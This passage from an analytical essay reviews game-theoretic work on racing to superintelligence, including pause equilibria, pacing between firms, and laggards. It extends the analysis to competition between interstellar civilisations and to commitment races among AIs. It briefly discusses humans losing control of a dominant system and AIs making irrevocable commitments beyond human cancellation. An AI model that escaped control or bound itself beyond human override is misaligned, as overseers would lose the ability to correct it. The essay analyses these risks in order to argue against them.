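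The first danger is war. If a superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this. The first is that its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The second is secrecy, but the project would be too large to hide. The third is that the rivals expect to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Security that stops rivals from keeping up by stealing the research also gives them more reason to attack.

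Even if the United States avoided a war, it might lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that under the assumption of military dominance, losing control is both worse and more likely. A system that can overwhelm every army on Earth could also overwhelm the country that built it. To get that far ahead of everyone, including other advanced AIs, the system would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

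Finally, a system that gave the United States power over other countries would give the few people in charge of it power over the United States. Katzke and Futerman think this could end liberal democracy there, even if the system did exactly what its operators wanted. That risk is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but a weaker one for leaders who expect to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither race. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing only if its rival is racing.

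In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would dominate anyone. They suppose that AI advances through many levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could overpower one at level 29. There are several reasons why a large lead may be hard to get:

- Returns from extra data and computing power may diminish, which makes it easier to catch up than to push ahead.
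- Spies could steal the leading model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and stopping the best-resourced states takes level five.
- A country that was falling behind could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
- Military strength may still depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture even with better AI.

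If AI began to improve itself very rapidly, a small lead could become a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would dominate.

The argument starts from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revises them in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races |
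|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. Only the last revision produces a trust game, so the argument in this form relies heavily on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. It could rely on them less if the risks of racing also counted against a country that races alone, since a reckless project can fail without a competitor.

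*The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* make opposite assumptions about whether superintelligence brings domination, but either assumption weakens the case for racing. If it does, trying to build it first invites an attack. If it doesn't, there is less to gain from being first (a lower *W*, in Roussel and colleagues' terms), so the prospect of a less severe disaster would be enough to make a state prefer to pause.

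### Firms that can slow down and speed up

In the models above, each side chooses once, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can do this at any moment. In their earlier model, a firm that stopped could not start again.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond this limit, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger stays the same or grows as the firm goes further. As before, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm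 to other people.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability, at a rate α, and fall with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Suppose the two firms are equally capable and exactly at the safety limit. If both slow from full speed to *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, each gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth but gets (1 − *g*)β back because its rival has slowed too, for a net cost of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α.

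These two costs are the boundaries in the paper's main result. The paper measures the danger of racing as a constant rate of disaster. If the danger grows as the firms go further, it uses the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.

- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
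- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances is not.

The last result holds because a firm that is slightly ahead would rather wait at the safety limit for a while, even if its rival never slows down. Nobody is in danger until the rival catches up, and the leader values that period of safety more than its lead.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, pacing forever is worth about 0.40 to each firm and racing forever about 0.34, in units based on the firm's current profits. Both firms would be better off pacing, but they will race if each expects the other to.

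A greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier in this model, though not in Tan's, because here a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, at least for a time. Faster safety research also helps, as does patience, because patient firms give more weight to profits that a disaster would destroy.

A real industry might fail to meet two conditions for pacing. First, the firms must not already be too far past the safety limit. If they are, waiting for safety research to catch up sacrifices too much growth and leaves them exposed to danger in the meantime, so they keep racing. Second, each firm must be able to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models in private and reveal them only after a delay. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short. In the example above, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.6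 units of time when the danger is 0.9, and less than 0.1 when it is 0.6. A firm that cheats for longer than this gains more from its lead than it can expect to lose from punishment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

### Whether leaders see the danger

A state responds to the danger it perceives, which may not be the real one. Roussel and colleagues recognise this and argue that perceptions are changing. In March 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems attracted more than 30,000 signatures. In a poll that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. At a summit in the United Kingdom, twenty-eight countries later signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

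This shows that many people are worried, but it is weak evidence that *C* has passed the threshold, because a leader who fears a disaster may still fear losing more. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who also oppose a race, think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Leaders who do take it seriously may gamble. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red".

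Both states also have to see the danger, because one complacent state is enough to start a race that the other doesn't want. Roussel and colleagues give the two states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs to future work. But suppose, in the simplified case, that one state estimates *C* at 1 and the other at 5. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer that both paused, but it does better by racing than by letting the first win, so both race.

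Rendall and colleagues think there is still time to prevent a race. In their view, China's public statements and actions do not clearly show that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips. Much of the talk of a race comes from the American tech industry, which has an interest in avoiding regulation. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States could still avoid provoking a race by showing restraint. However, public statements would not reveal a secret project, and China could change course if it came to believe the American rhetoric.

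### A laggard with little to lose

Roussel and colleagues' model also shows why a state that is behind may be the hardest to stop. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.3, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. The laggard has about a 5 percent chance of winning if both pause, and an 18 percent chance if it alone races. It will race unless *C* is above 3.9, whereas a state level with its rival would agree to pause at 1.6. The frontrunner will pause at any *C* because it will probably win anyway, so a large lead makes a state more willing to pause but makes its rival harder to stop.

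This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to build up a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is under 3 percent if only the laggard races, compared with 15 percent if both do. But the model starts with the lead already in place. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to gain that lead without provoking a preventive war, and then choose safety over further advantage. They doubt that the current American government would make this choice.

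A leader could also offer the laggard a share of the benefits, which would make the laggard's gamble less attractive. At the same lead of 0.3, halving *W* lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.9 to about 1.5. But the laggard would have to trust the leader to keep its promise after winning.

Fudenberg and Koh are less worried about laggards. In their pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, but this does no harm because the danger depends only on the firm in front. The leader waits for its rival, and once they are level, both keep to the pace of safety research. These firms earn profits continuously and have no finish line, whereas Roussel and colleagues' laggard is chasing a prize that only one state can win. The doubts about domination therefore matter here too, because a laggard has less reason to take a desperate risk if being second is tolerable.

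Satisfying everyone may be harder when there are more than two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would shrink the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have competed with the largest companies. But if many developers could build a dangerous system, the least cautious might decide what happens to everyone.

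### Getting to the better outcome

Even if every player sees the danger and nobody is far behind, a trust game can still end in a race. A larger *C* does not rule this out, but it means that a state can be less sure of its rival and still pause. In the simplified case, if *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

*p* ≥ 0.425/(0.075 + 0.15*C*).

When *C* is 3, a state has to be 81 percent sure that its rival will pause, but only 27 percent sure when *C* is 10.

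Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect, because the worse a race would be compared with joint restraint, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. This is their main reply to people who think no agreement could be checked well enough. With the payoffs in their illustration, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. They add that two governments that know each other to be rational would have little reason to cheat, so inspections would mainly be needed to get an agreement started. Trust would then grow as each side saw the other comply.

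Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a state that expects its rival to race. They do not say what it should do if it is certain that the rival will race no matter what, because they think no state is ever in that situation. A state that holds back gives its rival less reason to race, and it can also offer joint research, agree to inspections or threaten sanctions. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage the rival's project, which could buy time but might lead to war.

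These replies are strongest when racing alone is nearly as bad as being beaten. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case where it isn't. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will then develop the system, despite the danger to everyone. To change its mind, an agreement would have to make it more than 90 percent sure that China was holding back.

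## The case that one planet's settlement fails when civilisations meet

On a third view, an agreement among Earth's developers and states to slow down would solve the problem only for Earth, even if it held. Competition would return when their descendants or AIs met those of another planet, because the agreement would not bind the other civilisation. A civilisation that hurried could then gain an advantage over one that took its time.

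### A future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which unchecked competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't qualify, because Assadi counts it as a choice.

The rise of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. But farmland supports more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though nobody decided that humanity should farm.

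Assadi sees three ways to avoid such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that help people compete but that hardly anyone wants.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
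- A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders could go on living as hunter-gatherers partly because, for a long time, no farming society had ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without world government, coordination or strong enough defence, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone might give a 60 percent chance that there is no world government, a 50 percent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50 percent chance that defence is not strong enough either. They must then accept at least a 15 percent chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out first.

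The "world" here means everywhere that humans or their successors live, including other planets, but excludes aliens. In a footnote, Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the same challenges will arise every time civilisations from different planets meet. Assadi leaves this aside to limit the paper's scope, "not because it is unimportant".

Finnveden's point raises the estimated chance of failure. When two civilisations first meet, no government stands above both, so the first way out is unavailable. If the other two guesses stay the same, the minimum chance of failure rises from 15 to 25 percent, and the civilisations face it again at each new meeting. If the chance were exactly 25 percent each time and the meetings were independent, the chance of getting through four meetings without a failure would be 32 percent.

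### One government and its borders

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain. A world government is one form of singleton. It would end the race on its own planet because nobody else there could start a rival project.

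But a singleton settles matters only where it has power. If two planetary governments expand until they meet, neither is supreme over the space they share. If one cannot hold off the other, it no longer meets Bostrom's definition, even if it firmly controls its own planet.

Expansion could also break up a civilisation from within. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models the economics of interstellar colonisation. In his model, settlers land at a star, build up a colony, and launch "seeds" towards stars further out. The settlers' values vary, each colony makes its own decisions, and whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces claims to empty stars, because enforcement would be especially hard against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

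Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so each colony founds two more. A colony that launched sooner, with only 600 seeds, would still found more than one on average, and its descendants would take the next stars before the slower settlers arrived. Competition therefore favours earlier launches until each colony founds only one more on average. Any faster strategy would then die out. Frontier settlers end up moving at the highest speed they can sustain and putting almost everything they grow into seeds that perish on the way. Those at the front come to want mainly to stay there, whatever the first settlers wanted. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

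A civilisation might prevent selection for speed among its own settlers by fixing their values before they leave, since selection can act only on differences between them. In later work, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. But a civilisation that succeeds could still meet another whose frontier settlers have undergone millions of years of selection for speed.

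*Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, gives a reason to expect less waste. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection has many generations to work on. Ships that fly straight to distant galaxies need far fewer generations. Even extremely fast ships could get their fuel from a region that is tiny compared with the space they would reach. But Sandberg also warns that nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances, so settlers who leave without good ground rules could still waste resources on a huge scale.

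### When the borders would meet

Expanding civilisations may not meet for a very long time. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when they will meet, using a model of "grabby" civilisations. These spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and last until another such civilisation displaces them.

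The model starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early when many stars will last far longer than the Sun. If advanced life requires *n* unlikely evolutionary steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet rises with time to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce advanced life, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Humans' early appearance is less surprising if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, because any species that finds itself in empty space must have appeared before they arrived.

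Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. They estimate how fast these civilisations expand from the empty sky, since slow expanders would show up as large patches, while the light from very fast ones would arrive only shortly before the civilisations themselves. The results suggest that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

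The evidence for this is indirect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without changing the look of the regions they occupy, so an empty sky would be weaker evidence that nobody is near. If Bostrom is right that the observable universe probably contains no other civilisation, there may also be nobody to meet. The model also leaves open what happens at the borders, where Hanson and colleagues say civilisations might fight or live in peace.

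### Agreements across light-years

Two civilisations that met could try to reach their own agreement, but negotiating and enforcing it would be much harder than it is for states on Earth. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a spherical domain with 100,000 galaxies would have a radius of about 230 million light-years, and one with 30 million galaxies a radius of about 1.5 billion. An offer from the centre of even the smaller domain would take about 230 million years to reach the border. The settlers there would have to negotiate for themselves or follow instructions written long before anyone knew whom they would meet.

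Inspection has the same problem. Settlers on either side of a border could watch each other's nearby ships, but a telescope pointed at the centre of the other domain would show it as it was hundreds of millions of years ago. A civilisation could build weapons there long before its neighbour found out.

Punishment would also come late. In the repeated game described earlier, with certain detection, the threat of punishment works if the players give the next round at least half as much weight as the current one. Suppose cheating goes unpunished for 5 million years, the time a signal takes to reach the Andromeda galaxy and return. A civilisation that valued each year one millionth less than the year before would give the next round a weight of 0.7 percent. For the threat to work, it would have to discount the future by no more than about one part in 7 million a year, including any discount for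 the chance that either side will cease to exist. Very stable AIs might be that patient. Neighbouring settlements a few light-years apart could respond to each other within decades, so peace along the border may be easier to keep than an agreement about what happens deep inside each domain.

The two sides might get around the delay by jointly building machines to enforce an agreement on the spot. Assadi discusses this idea, which comes from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and doubts that each side could trust the other not to tamper with the design. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that appeared reliable but could give false results. The winning program could register an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Civilisations that had only just met would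 have to check machines based on each other's technology, with much less shared experience than states on Earth have.

### Whether rivals are a reason to hurry

If whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, Earth's civilisation loses some territory for every year it delays out of caution. A developer could cite this as a reason to build superintelligence quickly. A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed for *T* years fills a volume proportional to *T*³. If it starts *t* years late and stops expanding on the same date, the volume is proportional to (*T* − *t*)³. When *t* is small compared with *T*, the civilisation loses about 3*t*/*T* of the volume.

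If *T* is a billion years, the loss from a century's delay is 3 parts in 10 million. The table gives the loss at the two ends of Hanson and colleagues' range.

| Delay | Borders meet in 200 million years | Borders meet in 2 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00015% | 0.000015% |
| 10,000 years | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| 1 million years | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Even these figures are probably too high. If a late starter and its neighbour expand towards each other at the same speed, the delay makes them meet slightly later and moves their border by only half the distance the late starter would have covered in that time.

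If a century of safety work raised the chance of building superintelligence safely from 80 to 81 percent, the expected volume under a successful civilisation would rise by 1.25 percent. That gain is about 40,000 times the loss from starting a century late when *T* is a billion years.

Waiting may even save time. Sandberg shows that a ship that leaves *d* years late but flies at speed *v*₂ instead of *v*₁ still arrives first if *L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) is greater than *d*, where *L* is the distance. For ships near the speed of light and a target a billion light-years away, a speed gain of one part in 10 million makes up for a century's wait.

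This reasoning fails when the rival is close. If the borders were going to meet in 1,000 years, a civilisation that delayed by a century would lose 27 percent of the volume. Rivals from the same planet are closer still. Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target by sending faster ships. The weaker group's best hope is to launch early and in secret. Space settlement therefore gives companies and states on Earth one more reason to race each other, even though Earth as a whole has almost no reason to hurry. A local agreement that covered space settlement could remove that reason to race.

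Waiting could also expose a civilisation to unrelated disasters. Even a one-in-a-million chance per century that such a disaster ends civilisation would matter more than the lost territory, though it would still be tiny compared with the gain from safety in the example above. Volume is also the wrong measure if a civilisation that gets ahead can destroy the others.

### Mistakes and weapons that spread

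In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that some disasters could destroy a civilisation that had spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might create a bubble of more stable space, which would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone guesses there is a 50 percent chance that physics allows this. Other candidates include self-replicating machines and a hostile superintelligence.

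Stone thinks creating superintelligence may always be dangerous, even after someone elsewhere has learned to control it, because technology tends to favour destruction over defence. If Stone is right, a planet could build superintelligence safely and still be destroyed because another planet built it unsafely.

The danger grows with the number of civilisations. If each of a billion star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent in the first century and over 99.99 percent after ten. Stone concludes that if aliens exist, nobody has a long-term future. If humanity is alone for now, Stone suggests that people could give up colonising the galaxy and expand only in digital worlds. If they do colonise it, they would need a system of government that spreads through space with them or ahead of them, watches for every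 route to disaster, and brings in or works with any new civilisations it finds. Stone admits that these requirements come close to describing God, and would ban interstellar travel until such a system exists.

A similar dispute concerns human colonies alone. In *Nautilus*, Phil Torres argued that colonising space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's picture of a war of all against all "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

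Stone's calculation holds only if the risk persists and the star systems are independent. If the total risk were 1 percent in the first century and halved in each later one, the chance that the disaster ever happened would stay below 2 percent. If copies of one careful AI ran all the star systems, adding more systems would add little danger. However, a careful civilisation could not arrange this for aliens who developed on their own.

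Several of the disasters may also be avoidable or impossible. One reader, in a comment on Stone's essay, replies that most of them either allow a defence, as with self-replicating machines, or depend on doubtful physics. There is a more detailed case for defence in an analysis of war between galaxies by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which Rob Wiblin (2026) presents for the non-profit 80,000 Hours. It considers two neighbouring civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy, and three kinds of weapon:

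- Lasers give no warning, but the attacker has to aim at where a target will be millions of years after its last sighting. They could destroy planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not scattered habitats that keep changing course at random.
- Projectiles can steer, but they are slower than light. If the defender sees the launch, a projectile from 2.5 million light-years away at 90 percent of light speed gives more than 250,000 years' warning. The defender needs only to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it.
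- Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival, so they must carry fuel for braking, as a passage from Millidge in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. By Sandberg's formula, a ship at 87 percent of light speed must weigh at least 3.7 times its payload before braking, even with a perfect engine. The exhaust would also give it away.

A losing defender could still destroy its own resources and leave the invader with a net loss. Sandberg thinks this would deter anyone who invades for resources, though not an attacker with other aims.

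Wiblin concludes that the universe will probably become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Civilisations could then live side by side without an agreement, because they would have a defensive advantage, the third of Assadi's ways out. But that advantage protects only civilisations that have already spread out. A hostile civilisation that controlled a nearby galaxy could blow Earth apart with a laser in a few thousandths of a second. Wiblin takes Earth's survival as good evidence that no such civilisation is nearby. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if Earth had been destroyed.

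Distance may help even against vacuum decay. Another comment on Stone's essay argues that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could put some of humanity's descendants permanently out of danger. This would depend on the expansion of space, because a bubble growing at the speed of light would otherwise eventually catch anything slower. Sandberg puts the limit of what we can ever reach at about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light-years, and a bubble that starts beyond that distance today will never arrive here. But the nearest grabby civilisations would be much closer than that, so distance would not protect Earth from them.

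Hurrying would not protect Earth either. If the nearest rivals are hundreds of millions of years away, Earth cannot reach them in time to prevent an accident in the next few centuries, and it would get no warning of a bubble already on its way. A superintelligence built in haste would only add another place where the disaster could start.

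## The case that civilisations which never meet race to commit first

Some researchers suspect that two civilisations have a harder time reaching agreement if they can never meet, even though they have no border to fight over and cannot send each other weapons. Such civilisations can only predict each other, which gives each a reason to settle its demands early, before it has thought them through. If each side settles its demands without considering the other, those demands may be impossible to reconcile.

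Still, if civilisations care about places they cannot reach, as Bostrom suggests they might, one could threaten another without meeting it. The first might resolve to fill some of its own galaxies with things the other hates unless the other uses a tenth of its galaxies in a way the first would like. Nobody delivers this threat, so it works only if the other civilisation predicts it and gives in.

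Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the worry. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes are very high. If an AI shared its makers' values but got into fights with other value systems across the universe, its makers could end up wishing they had built one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

### Why it pays to commit early

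The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. They ignore history, including whether someone's malice created their situation. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to any threat they believe, unless doing so would invite too many more threats.

Such agents gain a large advantage by committing first, like the driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. If two agents are dividing a pie and one has made itself unable to accept less than 90 percent, the other can choose only between 10 percent and nothing.

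Committing is a gamble if you don't know whether the other side has already committed. Treat the ranks in the earlier table for chicken as numerical values, and let *k* be the chance that the other player has irrevocably committed to hurrying. A flexible player waits, even against one that has committed. If you commit, you get 4 against a flexible player and 1 against a committed one, so your expected value is 4 − 3*k*. If you stay flexible, you get 3 against a flexible player and 2 against a committed one, so your expected value is 3 − *k*. Committing is therefore better when *k* is below one half. If both players think the other is probably flexible, both commit and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying flexible.

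A worse crash should make the agents more careful. If the crash is worth −97 instead of 1, committing pays only when *k* is below 1 in 100. If the agents knew the true value of *k*, commitments would spread only until *k* reached that level, and two agents would crash once in 10,000 encounters. The temptation to commit therefore leads to disaster only if the agents also underestimate how many others have committed. If every young AI guesses that only one in 200 has done so, they will all commit, and every pair will crash.

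### Why "first" does not mean earliest

In Kokotajlo's argument, who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose civilisation B is a billion years older than civilisation A. B works out from physics and biology how a species like A's would behave, and concludes that A's AI will commit to a certain demand. A's AI will make that commitment without ever having considered B. If B is still flexible, it will adapt to the demand, even though A's AI doesn't exist yet. A is first because B's decision depends on A's and not the other way round.

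Knowledge can therefore weaken an agent's position. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel cannot frighten a blindfolded rival. Similarly, an AI that never models other civilisations cannot respond to their demands, although they can still model the AI.

An AI cannot bluff if others can reproduce its reasoning, whereas a human driver can pretend to have no brakes. If the AI would give in once it learned of a threat, others will know this and have a reason to make the threat. To deter them, it must actually have decided to refuse before it learns what they want. Kokotajlo concludes that such an agent is under constant pressure to commit before it has thought for longer.

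### Committing to everything at once

An agent could go further and become updateless, meaning it follows the policy that was best according to its earlier beliefs, even when new information makes another act look better. Decision theorists often illustrate this with a bet called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying just loses you $100. An ordinary agent that had made no promise would then refuse, while an updateless one would pay.

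Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, because the agent's policy covers every threat and offer it might receive. If other agents can predict what the agent will do, these commitments are valuable, so it has a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible.

But the policy is only as good as the beliefs behind it. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before it fixes its policy. It may be stuck with a mistake if it stops too soon, but if it thinks for too long, it may discover that another agent has already made a demand and decide that giving in is best. An updateless agent can still learn, since its policy can prescribe a different response to each discovery. However, it weighs these discoveries by the odds it gave them at the start, and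 it cannot plan for anything it never imagined. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless after first hearing of the idea, and was later glad that humans cannot really bind themselves in this way.

### Two fair rules that clash

Agents can end up in conflict even if none of them wants to bully anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. One objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

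Both rules come from the economic theory of bargaining and are based on what each side gains compared with having no agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose agents A and B divide a resource, and A gets a share *x*. A's utility is 2*x* until *x* reaches one half, then stays at 1 because A has all it can use. B's utility is 1 − *x*. Without an agreement, both get a utility of 0.

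- Under the Nash rule, they maximise 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half.
- Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, they compare each utility with its maximum, which is 1 for both. The fractions are equal when 2*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* is one third.

| Outcome | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
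| Conflict | None | 0 | 0 |

Each side has a reasonable case. If A could use the whole resource, so that its utility rose to 2, both rules would give A one half. The limit on what A can use only removes outcomes that neither rule would have selected, so A can argue that the limit should make no difference. B can reply that an equal split gives A everything it could want but gives B only half.

Now suppose A commits to punishing anyone who leaves it with less than one half, and B commits to punishing anyone who takes more than one third. No share for A is both at least one half and at most one third, so every possible division triggers a punishment. If the conflict destroys the resource, both get 0, although either rule alone would have allowed a division that gave each of them at least one third.

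The agents clash because each has chosen the rule that favours it. If A had committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, any share for A between one third and one half would have satisfied both. An agent that commits before it knows whom it will face may not know which rule favours it. If each agent tossed a coin to choose between these two rules, they would clash only one time in four. But there are many other notions of fairness, and some may be far more biased.

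Better information about what each side wants would not settle the dispute. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two rules to argue that cooperation can fail even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent, because one agent may consider an outcome fair while the other considers it exploitation.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues produced such failures in small AI systems. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing unless their choices match. They get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, and 2 each if both choose the second. Maximising the total payoff favours the first option, while protecting the worse-off player favours the second.

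The researchers trained the systems separately and then paired them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, they still cooperated. In the bargaining games, partners that followed the same fairness rule did slightly worse than systems trained together, and partners that followed different rules did much worse. In a coin-collecting game, some systems punished partners that followed a different fairness rule as if they had cheated.

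Stastny and colleagues also built systems that coordinated better because they could recognise when their partner was following another rule and switch to it. These failed only when the two had no acceptable rule in common. But a system that accepts either rule ends up with whichever one an inflexible partner prefers, so a system can gain by refusing to switch, and the incentive to commit first returns. Civilisations that never meet are also worse placed than these systems, which knew each other's payoffs and played many rounds. Such civilisations cannot watch each other's behaviour and adjust.

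### What a pact on Earth would leave open

If Earth's developers agreed to wait, Earth would not fall behind in a commitment race, because a civilisation that builds superintelligence a thousand years late can still be first in Kokotajlo's sense. A commitment race therefore gives a superintelligence a reason to commit early in its own thinking, but gives nobody a reason to build one sooner.

Earth's developers could also agree that none of their AIs will make irrevocable commitments until people understand bargaining better. Such a pact would be useful on Earth, where rival AIs could otherwise race to commit against each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that the ability to make commitments could help AI agents trust each other, but that others may believe a commitment only if no human can cancel it. This gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI. If several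 do so and their AIs make incompatible commitments, the result could be a commitment race or a conflict.

But the pact would not bind distant agents that never joined it, and Earth could not inspect them or stop them from committing.

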